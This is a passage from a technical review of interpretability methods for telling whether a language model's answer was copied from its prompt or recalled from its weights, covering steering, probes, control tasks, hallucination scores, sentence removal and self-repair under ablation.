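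The researchers computed what they call an arbitration vector from 7,642 data points covering 27 relations, such as place of birth. In one kind of passage, a false answer appeared in a statement about the subject of the question, for example that Elkhorn Ridge is on the continent of Dublin. In the other, the same word appeared in an unrelated sentence, such as one about gardening in Dublin. The vector is the difference between the average activations at the false answer:

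*v* = mean(unrelated passages) − mean(relevant passages)

They then added α*v* to the activations at the false answer in new prompts. A positive α should make a relevant passage look irrelevant to the model, so it recalls the true answer. A negative α should make an unrelated mention look relevant, so the model copies it. After testing strengths from 1 to 100 in both directions, they chose +30 for recall and −3 for copying. Strengths of 1 had too little effect, and strengths of 100 made the text incoherent.

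The next table gives the best result at any layer when the question came before the passage. PopQA and EntityQuestions are sets of factual questions.

| Model | Recall at +30, PopQA | Recall at +30, EntityQuestions | Copying at −3, PopQA | Copying at −3, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

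These numbers come from the caption of the paper's main results figure. The text gives different values for three of them: 42% for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions and, for T5Gemma on PopQA, 73% for recall and 54% for copying. The 42% is close to the 43% in another caption for Gemma when the passage comes first, so the text may report the result for the wrong order. With either set of numbers, the recall edit succeeded more often than the copying edit in every model.

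"Easier" must therefore mean something other than a higher success rate. Farahani and colleagues point out that copying needs a tenth of the strength and barely affects fluency, whereas restoring recall sharply raises perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is to the model). Copying also increased whether they added the vector at the false answer, the subject or the last token, while recall returned only when they added it at the false answer.

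Their explanation is that copying needs only a small boost to an existing route, while recall requires blocking a route that is already active. When they added the vector at the false answer, later layers attended less to that word and more to the subject, and the true answer then overtook the false one. They argue that intervening at the last token is too late because the model is already relying on the passage. A caption in the paper's appendix contradicts this by describing what appears to be the same experiment as successful at every position, but the same sentence appears under many figures and may be a mistake.

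The comparison between copying and recall has other weaknesses. The recall tests used passages that answered the question directly, while the copying tests used vague sentences, such as one saying that official logs include an entry with the false answer. The two tests therefore differed in difficulty. When the passage came before the question, copying at −3 peaked at 3% in Gemma, while recall still reached 43% to 70% across the three models. The claim that the last token is too late also doesn't hold in general. Minder and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both restored memorised answers by editing only that position, though they used larger models and chose their directions differently.

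The edit strengths also raise doubts about whether the models normally use this vector to choose between copying and recall. At α = 1, the edit adds the full average difference between the two kinds of passage at that layer. Restoring recall took 30 times as much, which probably pushes the activation far beyond its usual range. A natural signal spread over several layers might require a large edit at any one of them. But a strong enough disturbance could also restore recall by preventing the model from processing the false answer.

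### How steering can work on an unused direction

A small invented model illustrates the problem. Suppose an activation contains three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the gap between the logits of the passage's answer and the memorised answer is:

Δ = 2*a* + 5*c* − 1

In ordinary copying runs, *a* and *b* are both 1. In recall runs they are both 0. In both kinds of run, *c* is 0. The last two columns start from a recall run, where Δ is −1:

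| Number | Does it predict the source? | Δ after setting it to 1 by hand | Δ after replacing it with its value from a copying run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| *b* | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| *c* | No | +4 | −1 |

A probe could predict the source perfectly from *b*, even though *b* has no effect on the answer. Steering works best on *c*, but *c* never varies in ordinary runs, so it can't explain why the model sometimes copies and sometimes recalls. Only *a* both predicts the source and changes the answer when the experimenter swaps in a naturally occurring value.

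Such a swap can still mislead if the researcher chooses the direction for its effect on the answer. For example, a direction that mixes *b* and *c* equally has different values in copying and recall runs because *b* differs. Swapping that value raises both *b* and *c* to 0.5, and Δ becomes +1.5, so the model copies. The direction passes the test even though the model uses neither *b* nor *c* to choose between copying and recall. Minder and colleagues fitted their direction to change the answer, so it could be such a mixture. The correlation with the models' performance doesn't rule that out, because *b* also differs between the two kinds of run.

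### Swapping natural values

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, reduced this risk by choosing their directions without looking at the effect on the answer. Models follow a claim more often when it sounds authoritative, so the researchers varied how authoritative the prompt sounded. In their colour task, a high-authority prompt might say that the grass is definitely purple, while a low-authority prompt might call this an unverified rumour. The model then completed a sentence about the colour of grass, and the researchers compared its scores for 12 colours.

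To find the direction, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so the passage and the weights supported the same answer. They averaged the activations at the last position separately for high-authority and low-authority prompts, then took the difference between the two averages. Because these prompts contain no conflict, the direction can't simply reflect which source the model followed.

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts with false claims raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times it from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. Both interventions are larger than the natural difference, so they show only that the direction can control the answer.

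The main experiment uses natural values. The researchers ran both versions of a prompt and replaced the value along the authority direction in one with the value from the other. They did this at eight layers in turn, letting the model recompute the layers in between. Let *p*(high) and *p*(low) be how often the model follows the claim before the swaps, and *q*(high) and *q*(low) how often it does so afterwards. Their measure is:

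gap closure = ([*q*(low) − *p*(low)] + [*p*(high) − *q*(high)]) / [*p*(high) − *p*(low)]

Suppose the model follows 90% of high-authority claims and 10% of low-authority ones, and the swaps change these figures to 70% and 30%. The gap closure is (20 + 20) / 80 = 50%, because the gap has shrunk from 80 points to 40. If the direction carried the whole effect of authority, the swaps would exchange the two figures completely and the measure would be 200%. Each swap's average share of the authority effect is therefore half the gap closure:

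| Model | Gap closure | 95% confidence interval | Average share of the authority effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61% to 75% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 48% to 64% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30% | 25% to 37% | 15% |

Shih and colleagues state in their abstract that the swaps reproduce 30% to 68% of the shift in source choice, which overstates the effect by a factor of two. The effect is still real, because swaps along random directions closed almost none of the gap. They also tried directions that matched the overall pattern of variation in the activations. The authority direction had seven times the effect of the most effective of these in Qwen, but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. So there is good evidence that Qwen uses the authority direction when it chooses a source, and weaker evidence that Llama and OLMo do.

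A single direction also leaves most of the authority effect unexplained. On held-out colour facts, one direction per layer accounted for 33% of the effect in Qwen, two for 69% and four for 84%. But when the researchers fitted the directions with shuffled authority labels, two directions did at least as well as the originals in all 99 attempts, and four did so in 66. The additional directions influence the choice of source but aren't specific to authority. A later part of the model could still combine authority with other influences into one decision, as a single switch would require, but these experiments don't test that.

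### Moving a direction to another task

In the colour task, the authority direction generalises across several kinds of cue. Shih and colleagues computed separate directions from wording, source credibility, cited evidence and consensus, and each direction increased how often the model followed claims with the other cues. First-person confidence was an exception. In Qwen, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted the answers by only about one percentage point, and the direction computed from this contrast had little effect.

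Transfer to other facts was much poorer. A second task asked what objects are made of, with 12 materials as the possible answers:

| Task in Qwen2.5-7B | Gap closure with a direction from the same task | Gap closure with a direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |

In both cases the swapped values came from the task the model was doing, so the drop is due to the direction. For the materials task, the best control direction closed 4.3% of the gap, about half as much as the direction from the colour task did.

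The values themselves transferred well. Combining the direction from the materials task with values from colour prompts closed 68% of the gap. Average values worked as well as values from individual prompts. Only the value's rough level seems to carry over, and the researchers still need a new direction for each task to use it.

### A readable signal that stops affecting answers

Shih and colleagues also tested Qwen on facts about states and countries, which gave the clearest example of a direction that predicts a prompt's authority but has little effect on the answer when its values are swapped at a single layer. A direction from one set distinguished high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a random high-authority prompt has a higher value than a random low-authority one) between 0.995 and 1. The largest effect of swapping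 values at any one of the 28 layers was only 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states. By comparison, authority itself changed how often the model followed the claim by 0.454 and 0.492.

The model may still use the direction despite those small effects. In the colour task, swaps at a single layer were also weaker than repeated swaps, and directions from another task worked poorly. The researchers did not try repeated swaps on states and countries.

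Shih and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by lengthening the prompts with redundant statements that left the facts and possible answers unchanged. The effect of authority on the model's choices fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, but the authority signal kept about 90% of its strength and was still almost perfectly readable. Irrelevant padding reduced the effect similarly, so the particular wording of the added statements was not the cause. In the longer prompts, the model still encoded how authoritative a claim was, but this had little influence on whether it followed the claim.

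A signal can help check where an answer came from if it predicts the source, even if the model doesn't use it. But the link between an unused signal and the answer can disappear when the prompt changes, as it largely did here. This can happen even when steering with the signal works. A signal is a better candidate if natural changes in its value also change the answer, though the poor transfer between colours and materials suggests that it would still need testing on each new task.

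## Can a classifier on internal activations tell which source an answer used?

Several teams have trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights, and the best score about 0.96 on data similar to their training data. Scores drop to around 0.8 on prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. One probe fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage contained the right answer. The probes seem to rely partly on clues that usually go with copying or recall, such as whether the answer appears anywhere in the prompt.

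### How to build a source probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect runs with a known source, using either conflict prompts or prompts that rule out one of the sources.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and save the activation vector *h* there in every run. At the last token of the prompt the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe has to predict the source. At later tokens, the vector also carries information about the answer.
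3. Fit a logistic probe to some of the runs.
4. Test it on the remaining runs, ideally about different subjects, so that memorising names from the training runs doesn't help.

The probe in step 3 is the one introduced earlier, *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *p* is now the estimated probability that the answer came from the weights. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to make the following loss small on average, with *y* = 1 for recall and *y* = 0 for copying:

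loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

A single layer may not contain all the useful information. Brink and colleagues therefore let the probe blend the vectors from all layers, with one extra number θ per layer that sets its share:

α_ℓ = exp(θ_ℓ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ)

*h̄* = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ *h*_ℓ

*p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

If a model had three layers with θ values of 0, 1 and 2, the layers' shares would be 9%, 24% and 67%. Training the probe sets the θ values together with *w* and *b*, so the shares also show which layers the probe relies on.

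Some studies report accuracy and others report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of cases truly belonging to that label that receive it. On a balanced test set, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, and giving every case the same label gives 0.33.

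### Probes trained on conflicting prompts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used conflict prompts such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They first had each model complete the statement unaided and treated its answer as parametric knowledge, even if it was false. They then planted an answer to which the model gave a very low probability. They also removed cases where the subject's name resembles the answer, such as Croatia and Croatian, which avoids most of the problem that Campregher and colleagues found in another dataset.

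The facts covered eight groups of relations, such as geography, religion and media. The researchers trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so a probe couldn't succeed just by learning how a model handles capitals. They tried attention outputs and MLP activations from every layer of four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The highest accuracy was 87%, from a probe on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the last token of the relation in the unfinished sentence.

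The probes also did better than chance on activations at the planted word ("Japan" in the example), before the model had reached the unfinished sentence. At that point a probe can only be detecting conditions that make copying or recall more likely, such as familiarity with the subject. In all four models, subjects were more common in a large collection of training text when the model gave its own answer than when it repeated the planted one.

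As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the prompt, whose vector can't reflect the conflict that comes later. Accuracy was about 50%, which shows that the first token of a subject's name doesn't predict the source. The control doesn't rule out that the main probes detect familiarity with the subject, because the first token, such as "Elvis" in "Elvis Presley" or a fragment of a longer name, isn't enough to identify the subject.

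The models usually repeated the planted answer, so the researchers discarded most of those cases to balance the two labels. The standard deviation of a probe's accuracy across different random selections of the cases to keep was as high as 11 percentage points, but the main conclusions held.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), who later developed the SpARE steering method, ran a similar study in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They trained two kinds of probe on Llama 3 8B, both at the last token of the prompt. They added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in *w* to discourage the probes from relying on many dimensions, and they kept the training and test questions separate.

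One kind of probe detected whether a passage contradicted or supported the model's own answer, with 90% accuracy. This figure measures conflict detection, not source prediction. The other kind used only contradictory passages and predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own. Conflict detection was best at around layer 14 and source prediction at around layer 16 or 17.

Zhao and colleagues infer that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. The order in which probes can read two properties is weak evidence for this, since a model might use information before a linear probe can read it. But the steering experiments described earlier also located the choice of source at around layers 12 to 16 in Llama models.

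The study also found a difference that can be detected without training a classifier. When the model followed the passage, the values in its residual stream between layers 20 and 30 were more uneven, with a few large ones and many small ones. The overall size of the vectors didn't differ much.

### A probe trained without conflicts

Brink and colleagues trained on AttriWiki, in which a name is either known to the model and removed from the passage, or unknown and left in it. Each prompt ends with a cue such as "The king is called". Their datasets contain between 24,336 and 27,244 examples per model, and no Wikipedia article contributes to both the training and the test data. They compared three probes: one that reads only the final layer, the layer-weighted probe above, and a nonlinear version with a small hidden layer between *h̄* and the output. The table gives macro-F1 on the test data:

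| Model | Token | Final layer only | Layer-weighted | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First of the output | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Mistral 7B | First of the output | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First of the output | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Last of the name | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral 7B | Last of the name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last of the name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

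Blending the layers added 0.05 to 0.09 to the score, but the nonlinear step added at most 0.014. The layer-weighted probes relied most on middle and upper-middle layers, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama for the first output token and layer 14 for the end of the name. Scores were higher at the end of the name, possibly because the vector there encodes the whole name and therefore whether it is familiar.

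The researchers then tested the layer-weighted probe at the first output token on two public question sets, without retraining it. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers left out questions that the model could answer without the passage. WebQuestions has no passages. Depending on the model, the probe labelled 91.8% to 99.6% of the SQuAD answers as coming from the prompt and 95.5% to 99.6% of the WebQuestions answers as coming from the weights.

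These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a probe that detected only whether a passage was present would also score close to 100%. All the examples in each set have the same correct label, and the presence of a passage is enough to tell the two sets apart.

Conflict prompts are a harder test because a relevant statement precedes every question and the model also has its own answer. Here Brink and colleagues compared their probe with the best single-layer probe built by the method of Tighidet and colleagues:

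| Model | Probe trained on conflicts, conflict prompts | AttriWiki probe, conflict prompts | AttriWiki probe, AttriWiki test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.640 | 0.771 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.757 | 0.793 | 0.912 |

The AttriWiki probe did better in all three models, although its training data contained no conflicts. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the AttriWiki probe uses activations at the first output token and the other probe uses activations at the last prompt token. The margin for Qwen is also small relative to how much the choice of examples affected accuracy in the original study.

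The drop from about 0.92 to about 0.79 matters more to anyone who wants to use such a probe. Brink and colleagues attribute part of it to topics that AttriWiki hardly covers. On facts about companies and their products, the probe scored 0.541 in Llama and only 0.369 in Mistral, close to the 0.33 it would get by giving every answer the same label. But unfamiliar topics can't explain most of the drop. Geographical facts, which Wikipedia covers well, made up at least 70% of the conflict prompts for each model, and the probe scored only 0.763 to 0.837 on them.

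### What else the probe might detect

On most of these tests, a text search would do at least as well as the probe. On the conflict prompts, checking whether the output repeats the planted answer gives the correct label by definition. The same check would work for nearly all of AttriWiki, apart from answers that use a different form of the name. A probe would be more useful where a text search fails, or where someone needs a prediction before the model answers.

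The probe may even work much like a text search, because induction heads probably make the activations at the first output token reflect whether that token has already appeared in the prompt. To test for this shortcut, Brink and colleagues prompted Llama with passages that contained the right answer word for word but in an unrelated context. The layer-weighted probe's accuracy was 0.724 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.541, close to chance. The nonlinear probe's small advantage on AttriWiki therefore seems to come from relying more on repeated words.

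The labels in this test are less certain than those in the others. The researchers didn't check that the passages were irrelevant. Even an irrelevant passage could contribute to the answer, because an attention head that copies names might attend to "Paris" in a sentence about fashion and raise the logit for that word. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes could therefore be correct. Still, a text search would label every one of these answers as copied, so the linear probe must be using more than the presence of the word.

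The probe could also use the wording of the passages, since the model's activations reflect it. Brink and colleagues trained ordinary text classifiers to predict the label from the passage alone, and these reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67. Passages with the name left in more often contained phrases such as "named" and "born in", while those with the name removed had more general words such as "countries". These differences are too weak to explain the probe's score of 0.92 by themselves. However, the text classifiers didn't see the model's output, so they couldn't check whether the answer appeared in the passage.

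The most serious alternative explanation is familiarity. All the names labelled as recalled in AttriWiki are ones the model knew, and all those labelled as copied are ones it failed to produce in the knowledge tests. A probe could therefore score well by reading the familiarity features described earlier. The next table shows how closely familiarity and the presence of the answer follow the correct label in the tests without a conflict:

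| Test | Does the model know the fact? | Is the answer in the prompt? | Correct source | Result for the layer-weighted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, name removed | Yes | No | Weights | Macro-F1 0.91 to 0.92 (with the next row) |
| AttriWiki, name left in | No | Yes | Prompt | See above |
| SQuAD | No | Yes | Prompt | 92% to 99.6% correct |
| WebQuestions | Assumed | No | Weights | 95.5% to 99.6% correct |
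| SQuAD with a random passage | Yes | No | Weights | 92% correct |
| SQuAD with the answer in an unrelated passage | Assumed | Yes | Weights | 72% correct |

In the first five rows, the answer comes from the weights whenever the model knows the fact, and from the prompt whenever the prompt contains the answer. A probe could therefore do well on all five by detecting only whether the model knows the fact, or only whether the prompt contains the answer. The result with random passages does show, as intended, that the probe isn't simply reacting to the presence of a passage. The two properties indicate different sources only in the last row, which also has the lowest score.

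Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. In the conflict prompts the model has its own answer to every question, so a signal that only separated known from unknown facts would be the same for both labels, yet the probe still scores 0.77 to 0.81. When the model knows the fact and the passage also states it, the probe labels 87.1% of answers as coming from the prompt, which familiarity alone wouldn't predict. Familiarity could still contribute, because its degree varies even among known facts, and Tighidet and colleagues found that it correlates with the source. It could account for much of the score on AttriWiki but probably less on conflict prompts.

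More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. Without conflict prompts, a researcher who wants to be sure that an answer was copied has to choose a fact the model doesn't know, and one who wants to be sure that it was recalled has to choose a fact the model does know. The label therefore always matches whether the model knows the fact. Conflict prompts separate the two, but a probe trained on them may detect how the model resolves a contradiction. Training without conflicts and testing with them, as Brink and colleagues did, guards against both problems better than using either kind of prompt alone, so 0.77 to 0.81 is a better estimate than 0.96 of how well their probe detects the source.

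A related method has the same problem with whole documents. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal representations when the document in the prompt was in its training data and when it wasn't. According to the paper's appendix, a model may still read a familiar document from the prompt, so a difference between the two groups of documents doesn't show whether any particular answer came from memory.

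### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-label check mentioned earlier. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, and with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

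selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger nonlinear probe is almost as good at learning arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the activations contain. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

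*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how control tasks are built. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, so the task may be too unlike the real one for a fair comparison.

For source probes, a direct equivalent of the control task would give each name a random label. This would catch a probe that memorises names, but separating the training and test data by article already makes that difficult. It wouldn't catch a probe that reads familiarity, because familiarity matches the real labels and not the random ones. Such a probe would score poorly on the control task and so get a high selectivity score.

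A control for familiarity has to target familiarity specifically. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes this kind of control for a different confound, position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

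Applying the same idea here would mean shuffling source labels among facts that the model knows equally well. This isn't possible with AttriWiki, because all its known names have one label and all its unknown names have the other. It would be possible with conflict prompts, where models copy on some questions about familiar subjects and recall on others.

### Scoring copying heads and MLP layers directly

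*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) calculates two scores from components that earlier research had linked to copying and recall, rather than letting a probe find any pattern that predicts the label. The paper uses these scores to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, which it defines as statements that contradict the retrieved document or are not supported by it. It considers only cases in which the document is accurate and relevant.

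The external context score measures how closely the output matches the parts of the document that an attention head attends to. For each output token, it takes the 10% of document tokens with the most attention from that head and averages their final-layer vectors to get *e*. It then compares *e* with *x*, the final-layer vector at the output token:

external context score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖)

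The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. ReDeEP uses it only for selected copying heads, which it finds with a less compute-intensive approximation of the eigenvalue method described earlier.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP layer changes the model's prediction. It applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer, which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, *P* and *Q*. With *M* as their average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

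parametric knowledge score = ½ Σ *P* log(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q* / *M*)

The final score adds up both measures over the selected MLP layers and heads, and averages the result over the output tokens:

hallucination score = α Σ (parametric knowledge scores) − β Σ (external context scores)

Both α and β are positive, so an answer looks more suspicious when MLP layers change the prediction more and the output is less similar to the document.

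In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger for heads that copy more strongly (a correlation of 0.41), but it appeared in almost every head, which suggests that the score mostly reflects a general similarity between the output and the document. Interventions gave more specific evidence. Disrupting the attention of the top 32 copying heads, or multiplying the output of five selected MLP layers by ten, reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring components did.

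The researchers tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts that people had checked for hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC for telling hallucinated texts from truthful ones:

| Model | External context score only | Parametric knowledge score only | Both | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
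| Llama 3 8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

Most of the performance comes from the external context score, and adding the other score raises the AUROC by less than 0.02. On a second dataset, Dolly, a version of ReDeEP that works on longer stretches of text reached between 0.735 and 0.842, compared with 0.704 to 0.721 for the best competing methods. That version uses attention to match parts of the output with parts of the document but measures their similarity with a separate text-embedding model, so its external context score is largely a comparison of two texts.

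Sun and colleagues' best settings also ranged from 1 to 11 copying heads and from 1 to 30 MLP layers, depending on the model, dataset and version. If the two scores measured copying and recall in a fixed set of components, the settings should have varied less.

Neither score identifies the source of an answer. Suppose an MLP layer changes the probabilities of "Tokyo" and "Paris" from 80% and 20% to 40% and 60%. The parametric knowledge score is 0.086 (with natural logarithms). The reverse change gives the same score because the formula treats *P* and *Q* symmetrically. A layer that strengthens the document's answer can therefore get the same score as one that promotes the recalled answer.

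The external context score could be high even when the model recalled the answer, if that answer happens to match the document. For example, the model might give a correct price without using the price list. The labels used to test ReDeEP wouldn't reveal this problem, because they record whether the document supports the text. Under these labels, a recalled price is truthful if it matches the list, and even a copied price is a hallucination if it comes from the wrong line.

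## What can be told when the prompt and the weights give the same answer?

If a document says that the capital of France is Paris and the model answers "Paris", the document supports the answer, but the model could have produced it anyway. The usual way to find a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. With an overdetermined answer, this test gives a misleading result for both sources:

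| Test | Answer | What the test seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Paris | |
| Remove the document | Paris | The document made no difference |
| Keep the document, disable the stored fact | Paris | The stored fact made no difference |
| Remove the document and disable the stored fact | Something else | At least one of them was needed |

The second and third tests show that each source was sufficient for the answer. They don't show which source carried the computation, meaning which one actually raised the logit of "Paris" in the original run. An invented model makes the difference clearer. Suppose it answers "Paris" whenever copying and recall together add more than 2 to that word's logit:

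| What happens in the original run | Copying adds | Recall adds | Total | Total without the document | Total with the stored fact disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies, with recall in reserve | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The model recalls, with copying in reserve | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The model does both | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is "Paris" in every case. Logits are more informative, because the total falls from 8 to 4 if the model was both copying and recalling. But a model that only copies and one that only recalls have identical totals in all three columns, so even exact logits wouldn't distinguish them.

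Replacing the document with the one about Tokyo is more informative than removing it, since a model that then answers "Tokyo" must have copied the answer. But this test only shows what the model does with a false document. Zhao and colleagues' probe could usually detect whether a passage contradicted the model's own answer, so the model may well process true and false documents differently.

### Removing sentences from the prompt

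ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is a more refined version of the removal test. It estimates how much each sentence in the supplied text contributed to a response. The method removes many random sets of sentences, and each time computes the probability *p* that the model would still give its original response. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

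Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and the fitted number *w*ᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most scores are zero.

Suppose only one sentence in the document is relevant, so its score is roughly the change in the left-hand side when it is removed. These are invented probabilities for two answers:

| Answer | *p* with the sentence | *p* without it | Approximate score |
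|---|---|---|---|
| A price the model has never seen | 0.98 | 0.01 | 8.5 |
| "Paris" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The same attention heads could have copied both answers in the same way. The score for "Paris" is low only because the weights can supply the answer when the sentence is missing. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model needed the sentence, but a low score isn't evidence that it recalled the answer.

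ContextCite removes several sentences at once, so it can work even when a document states the same fact twice. Some of the random sets of sentences it removes will include both statements, and the probability of the answer will drop. It can't remove a fact from the weights, because it only removes text.

### When other components compensate

Researchers can also disable, or ablate, parts of the model, but self-repair makes the results harder to interpret, even when the answer has only one source. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts without a document, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

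"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer led a later one to contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as:

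self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred across several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

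Part of the effect doesn't involve another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number *S* that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, which lowers *S* to *S*′ and scales up everything that remains:

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original logit) + (*S*/*S*′) × (change in direct contribution)

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling alone makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they consider this figure rough.

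Self-repair doesn't always mean that ablation understates a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3. There are at least two possible explanations:

| Explanation | Later component, original run | Later component, head ablated | Net effect of the head in the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | 0 | +0.7 | 1.0 |
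| A later component was cancelling part of the head's output | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ablating a component understates its contribution if a backup takes over. If a later component was already cancelling part of its output, the ablation effect of 0.3 is the right figure and the direct contribution of 1.0 is too high.

Such cancelling seems to be common in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.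 They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so direct contributions measured in GPT-2 may be easier to interpret than those in newer models.

Self-repair could also make copying look more important than recall when both contributed equally. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, whereas name-mover heads have known backups. If the heads that recall facts also have backups, ablating them would change the answer less than ablating induction heads.

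### Holding everything else fixed

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible when a backup takes over, the one that produced the answer in the original run or the one that would have replaced it. They suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality. Roughly, a factor can count as a cause if removing it changes the outcome while certain other factors stay at the values they actually had.

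This rule separates cases that look the same under ordinary removal. In the invented model that copies with recall in reserve, recall actually added 0. If we hold recall at 0 and remove copying, the total falls to 0 and the model no longer answers "Paris", so copying was a cause. If we hold copying at 4 and remove recall, nothing changes. The same procedure identifies recall as the cause in the model that recalls with copying in reserve.

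If the model both copies and recalls the answer, removing either process still leaves a total of 4, which is enough for "Paris". Only removing both changes the answer, so under the theory copying and recall are parts of a joint cause. The question of which one produced the answer then has no single correct reply, though each supplied half of the total.

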